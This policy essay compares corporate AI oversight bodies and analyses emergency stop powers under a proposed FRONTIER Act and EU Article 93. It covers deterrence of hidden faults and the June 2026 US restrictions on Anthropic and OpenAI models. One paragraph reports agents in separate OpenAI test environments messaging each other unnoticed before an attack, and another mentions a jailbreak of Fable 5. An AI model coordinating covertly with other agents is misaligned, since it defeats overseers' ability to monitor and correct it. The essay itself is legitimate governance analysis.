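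The Trust is much less open than the Oversight Board, which publishes its charter and its reasons. According to Yoshino and Lemos, the agreement that governs the Trust wasn't public in July 2026. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, so outsiders need the details to know how secure the Trust's power is. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the discussion with Yoshino, worries that the trustees' one-year terms encourage short-term thinking. But the trustees elect their own successors, so managers can't decline to renew a critic's term.

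OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can require safety measures, up to halting a release. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and is similar to the committee of directors that the White House accord asks every signatory to set up. Because OpenAI made these commitments to public officials, the committee has some outside backing that Anthropic's trustees and Meta's Board lack.

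| | Oversight Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Main power | Binding rulings on single posts | Appoints a majority of directors | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Who chooses members | The Board itself | The trustees | The foundation's directors |
| What is public | Charter, reasoned decisions, tracking of recommendations | General description, but not the governing agreement as of July 2026 | General powers, but not its decisions |

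The founding member writing in Just Security cites the committee as an example of accountability conducted in private, because it didn't stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. The committee might have examined the features and found them acceptable, so this isn't strong evidence that it is weak. But its decisions aren't public, so readers can't tell whether it approved the features after reviewing them or never examined them.

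The committee also depends on what managers and staff tell it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says that as early as May, before the Hugging Face attack, a team at OpenAI noticed agents in separate test environments sending each other messages but didn't understand the significance. A committee can't act on a warning that its own company's engineers have missed. A power to halt releases would also have applied too late, because the attack came from models OpenAI was still training and testing.

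### Panels that didn't last

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and closed it about a week later. Schuett and colleagues attribute the closure to opposition to some of its members. Thousands of Google employees had objected to one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. The council lacked the legitimacy to survive the dispute because Google had chosen its members, and with only an advisory role, it had no power that would have made it worth defending.

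The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted about three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project within days. The members had no power to stop the project, but resigning together drew more attention to their objection than another report would have.

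## Turning findings into action without running the system

If Axon's ethics board had controlled what the company sold, it could have stopped the school drones, but it would also have shared responsibility for every product it allowed.

Suppose an assessor finds that the filters on Larkfield's model let through too many dangerous questions about virology. If the assessor can only recommend stricter filters, Larkfield can ignore the advice. But if the assessor sets the filters itself and someone still gets help making a pathogen, it has to judge its own decision in the next assessment, and Larkfield can say it only did what the assessor wanted. An IVO would have a further reason to defend its decision, because under the FRONTIER Act it can lose its licence when a model it verified turns out to be unsafe.

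American law bars a firm that audits a public company from designing that company's financial systems or acting as its management. AI oversight can use the same separation. The assessor reports what is wrong and what result would fix it, and a body with legal authority decides whether to require that result. Larkfield's engineers choose how to achieve it, and the assessor then tests whether they have.

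### Six ways to act on a finding

The mildest way to act on a finding is to publish it. Larkfield doesn't have to change anything in response, although customers and insurers may press it to. The assessor can check whether Larkfield fixed the problem by running the same test on the next version, and can publish that result too. If the details of a finding would be dangerous to release, such as a working way around the filters, the assessor can publish only that a serious flaw exists.

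Under a duty to comply or explain, Larkfield has to adopt the recommendation or publicly explain why it won't. Listed British companies have worked under a similar rule since the 1990s, and its known weakness is that companies can give boilerplate explanations. The assessor can test a change that Larkfield says it has made, but it can only argue with a bad reason for refusing, so it helps to agree in advance on what counts as an answer. "We disagree" shouldn't count, but "our own test found 40 dangerous answers in 10,000, and here they are" should, because the assessor can check it.

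An assessor without powers can refer the finding to an authority that has them. Larkfield then has to answer to the authority, and the assessor stays out of the decision. The assessor can confirm that the authority received the evidence, but unless the law requires a reply, it may never learn what the authority did.

An authority can also set conditions on a release. A good condition specifies a result, such as fewer than 1% of dangerous requests getting through, and leaves the method to Larkfield. An authority that prescribes a particular filter becomes partly responsible for it. A result is also easier to check than a method. If the filters stop all of 300 fresh requests drawn at random from the agreed kind, the assessor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests get through. The assessor would have to repeat the test with new requests after each update.

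If the overseer has a veto, Larkfield must assemble its evidence and wait for approval before releasing anything. The overseer can check that the model on sale is the one it approved by comparing the two versions' statistical signatures. A veto is the strongest protection against a careless release, but it brings the dilemma back, because the overseer has approved every model on the market. The overseer will probably get more blame for one harmful release than for delaying ten useful ones, which makes it cautious before a release. After a release, it has a reason to play down bad news about the model it approved. A veto does less damage if the body holding it doesn't also carry out the assessments.

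The authority can order a temporary stop without anyone having to approve releases in advance. Larkfield then has to switch off the model or the risky function, keep the records and look for a fix. The stop ends on a set date unless the authority renews it with new reasons. Anyone can check whether a public chatbot is still answering, but confirming that Larkfield's own staff have stopped using the model requires logs and computing records.

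### Who would decide under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, sets out a detailed design for temporary stops that assigns the finding, the decision and the review to different bodies. An IVO that concludes a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against smaller frontier developers that have no IVO.

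An emergency order can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. It can apply in full, only to certain customers, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. The order must describe the danger, list the conditions for lifting the order and, if a fix could remove the danger, describe the fix that the developer has to carry out.

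The first order is provisional. The Secretary can issue it on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The longest timetable for a disputed order, without a renewal, would be as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
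| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after a hearing requested on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires, unless the Secretary renews it |

A final order needs a written finding that the danger exists. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Expiry dates are valuable because the stop ends unless officials justify continuing it. But 135 days is longer than the typical gap of about 110 days between major releases, so one order could make a developer miss a whole product cycle.

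No court can review the merits of a provisional order until a final order replaces it. For up to 45 days, the developer can contest the provisional order only at a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks, although the Secretary must share the evidence and bears the burden of proof. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during review unless the court suspends it. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, it seems that no court could ever rule on whether the danger was real. The developer could still argue that the law itself is unconstitutional, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

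Two other provisions give the Secretary wide discretion. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary can avoid the duty by publishing none. The bill also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this applies to the risk and not the disaster, which could be years away, though a court might well read "imminent" more strictly.

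The Secretary could also do too little. The bill does not require the Secretary to act on an IVO's referral or reply to it. Congress could require a reply with reasons, as it does from the Secretary of Transportation after an air-crash investigation, but with a deadline of days.

### Before the danger is imminent

Fathom wants the government to have tools for an earlier stage, when a company has a known weakness but no disaster is near, though the bill offers few of them.

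Suppose an IVO tells Larkfield that its filters are inadequate. Larkfield replies that it intends to do very little, and the Under Secretary receives the IVO's opinion that this isn't good enough. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for not answering or for misrepresenting its plans to the government, but it doesn't clearly fine a developer for honestly refusing to fix the fault. The Under Secretary can order another assessment, but it would presumably find the same fault.

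Regulations might fill part of the gap. The Under Secretary has to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the licensing rules must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though the bill doesn't say what those circumstances are. If the regulations stay weak, officials who want a fault fixed will have to wait or declare an emergency, and some will wait too long while others stretch the meaning of "imminent".

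The obvious addition is a power to order a developer to reach a stated result by a stated date. This power would give officials many more occasions to interfere, and they could use the bill's vague standard of acceptable risk to justify almost any demand. Congress could reduce that danger by allowing such orders only for weaknesses an IVO has already documented, and by letting the developer choose the method.

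The EU already has tools of this kind. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider meet its basic legal duties or reduce a systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. To request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation of the model that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on recalls doesn't mention an evaluation, but a recall must be "necessary and appropriate". None of these powers requires the Commission to show that a disaster is close. Article 93 doesn't set an expiry date, so a recalled model could stay off the market until the Commission reversed its decision or the EU's courts overruled it.

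Before making a request, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the provider. Christoph explains that if the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that no further action is needed. This suits an overseer that doesn't want to run the system, because the company designs the remedy and the Commission only decides whether it is enough.

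Christoph compares the procedure to one in EU competition law, under which Microsoft promised in 2009 to show Windows users a choice of web browsers. Microsoft left the choice out of an update, and about 15 million users never saw it from May 2011 to July 2012. The Commission, which had relied on Microsoft's own reports, fined the company €561 million in 2013. A screen missing from millions of computers went uncorrected for over a year, so a promise about how a developer trains its models would need an outside monitor with access to the training records.

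The Commission has talked about its strongest power but has not yet used it. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

### When hiding a fault pays

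All of these measures depend on someone knowing about the fault, and a developer that finds one first may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose it gains *g* by hiding the fault, for instance because a model stays on sale. The chance that an authority finds out is *p*. If that happens, the developer pays a fine *F* and suffers other losses *R*, such as lost customers and lawsuits. Hiding the fault doesn't pay when

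*p*(*F* + *R*) > *g*.

Suppose *g* is $200 million and *R* is zero. A developer certain to pay a $1 million fine would still keep $199 million, so the fine would not deter it at any value of *p*. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it once *p* exceeds 200/1,500, or about 13%.

The table applies this to the highest fines under three laws. For simplicity, it counts each continuing breach of the FRONTIER Act as a single violation and treats EU turnover as if it were in dollars.

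| Law and case | Highest fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, breach lasting 110 days | $110 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, breach lasting a year | $365 million | 55% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 110 days | $1.1 billion | 18% |
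| EU, company with $5 billion in turnover | $150 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU, company with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | 13% |

Even if detection were certain, Illinois would have to prove 68 violations to outweigh the $200 million gain. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines deter much better when a developer hides a fault for years, but poorly when it hides one for a single release cycle. The EU's maximum fine works well against very large companies. Christoph puts it at over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which would deter even if the chance of detection were only about 2%. But the maximum can't outweigh the gain for a company with turnover below about $6.7 billion, and a well-funded developer with a dangerous model might have much less revenue than that.

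These are maximum fines, and regulators seldom impose them. If the Commission fined the company with $50 billion in turnover $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, the company would profit from hiding the fault even if it were certain to be caught.

Other losses (*R*) can make up for a small fine. If exposure would cost a developer $1 billion in lost business, that loss and Illinois's $3 million fine would together be enough to deter it at a detection chance of about 20%. Nearly all of that deterrence comes from *R*, which depends on customers finding out, so a law that lets a company redact the embarrassing part of a report weakens its own penalties. Lawsuits also add to *R*. A White House task force is studying how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

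Raising the probability of detection, *p*, may be easier than raising the fine, *F*. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to look everywhere, but a developer's own employees often know about a fault. If 30 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an authority, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. That is double the probability needed for a $1.5 billion fine to deter. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the total falls to about 3%. Employees influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but protecting whistleblowers could plausibly do as much for deterrence as hiring several dozen more inspectors.

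A badly designed fine can encourage concealment. If a developer pays the same fine for a fault it reports as for one it hides, the fine it avoids by keeping quiet becomes part of *g*. Authorities should fine companies much less for faults they report promptly, and add a separate penalty for concealment. The formula also assumes that the company acts as one person. A manager who expects to leave within a year may hide a fault that will cost the shareholders far more later, which is a reason to penalise individuals too. The FRONTIER Act allows up to ten years in prison, but only for people who wilfully break an emergency order or get someone else to.

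An order to stop can cost a company far more than these fines. If Larkfield's best model earns $20 million a day, a 45-day provisional order costs the company $900 million before any court has considered the merits. Companies will obey a threat of that size even when the official making it is wrong or has a political motive.

### The release restrictions of June 2026

American officials restricted the newest models of two leading developers in June 2026 without using any law designed for the purpose. President Trump had planned to sign an order on model testing on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer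 shared it with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model first. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

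Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The order therefore affected more people than its wording covered, which is a risk whenever officials write a restriction without knowing how the company would carry it out.

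Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. Anthropic obeyed the letter, but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new model. It also said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

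Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Commerce had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never this broadly. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

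Within two weeks, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which weakens that suspicion a little. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that no American company had received such a request before a launch. OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company called the limits voluntary and wrote that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

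Both restrictions were short. Commerce lifted Anthropic's on 30 June, after the company agreed to stronger cybersecurity safeguards and closer cooperation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for wider release by 8 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

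### The government's reasons

The executive order says that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new security questions. The government wants to handle these by working with industry and hardening computer systems against attack. In OpenAI's case, the administration reportedly believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, defended the Anthropic order by saying that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

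These reasons are serious. A model that can find flaws in software gives defenders a head start if they get it before attackers do, and a government can't take back what attackers have already learned from it. There is also a case for some secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to fail them. The break-ins that companies disclosed later that summer made the general worry seem more justified.

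But the reasons support early testing more than they support the way officials acted. A government can keep test questions secret and still publish what it is testing for, what score counts as too dangerous and how long a review takes. When officials approved OpenAI's customers case by case, they were making an operating decision, so if one of those customers had misused the model, the government would have been investigating its own choice.

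### An unwritten licence

Dean Ball worked on the administration's AI Action Plan as a White House staff member and has since joined OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that it isn't OpenAI's view, Ball argues that the supposedly voluntary order had created a compulsory licensing system. One major problem, Ball writes, was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently including the officials in charge. Ball expected every request for a general release to be refused, because a company can't meet a standard that nobody has written down.

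Ball accepts that the security concerns are legitimate and that the government had to do something, but objects partly because of doubts about the government's competence. By Ball's account, officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and much of its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order. Ball adds that developers earn back a large part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Developers also need many real users to learn which safeguards work. And if only a few approved organisations can use the best models, those organisations will probably already be powerful.

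Ball was too pessimistic about the outcome, since the government said yes to both companies within three weeks. Ball's new employer also had money at stake. The complaint about unwritten requirements is better supported. Forlini (2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish its testing framework, and that only participating companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September, after officials had finalised it. A coalition from the left and the right called for its release, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company may therefore have to follow rules that only its largest competitors have read.

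In May, before Trump signed the order, Hatheway (2026) made the opposite complaint in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight and that a system designed with the companies under review can't be independent. Both critics can be right, because the strength of informal power depends on whether an official wants to use it. A developer with a dangerous model could legally decline the voluntary tests, while a developer with a fairly safe one could lose its customers overnight because of a letter.

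The FRONTIER Act would fix some of this. Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic the preliminary basis for its order, describe the danger in reasonable detail, and say how to get the order lifted. Anthropic could also have demanded a hearing. But because the restriction lasted 18 days, it would have ended while the order was still provisional under the bill, and no judge would have ruled on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

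The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit is valuable, but it covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. A few minor software flaws don't obviously threaten 50 lives, so Commerce could cite a lesser security concern and keep using export controls. To close this loophole, Congress would have to apply the same safeguards to any order that takes a model away from the public on security grounds.

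### Standards outside the White House's control

Written rules help less if one person controls everyone who applies them. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) quotes the post as a warning in a Fortune commentary, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. He argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House after the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants an industry regulator that reports to a Treasury official. In each case, the President could dismiss the person in charge. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint the licensing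 official.

Gadinis would instead have an independent board write the standard and auditors check developers against it, as in international accounting. The accounting profession set up its own standards committee in 1973 and controlled it for a quarter of a century, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board with no ties to the industry replaced it. Members work full-time, give up their positions at firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

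On 3 December the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

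The accounting history also shows the limits of the idea. The club reformed because a government agency could refuse it something it wanted, and companies follow accounting standards because governments require them to. Independence from industry doesn't guarantee independence from politicians. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the international board gave in to EU pressure and took only days to change a rule on valuing assets, skipping its normal consultation. An AI board would face similar pressure if its standard blocked a release that a president wanted.

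A standards board also couldn't order an emergency stop, so someone in government would still need that power. But a published standard from outside the White House would make the power harder to abuse. A judge reviewing the Secretary's order could ask which requirement the developer had failed, and a developer that had met all of them could say so in court.
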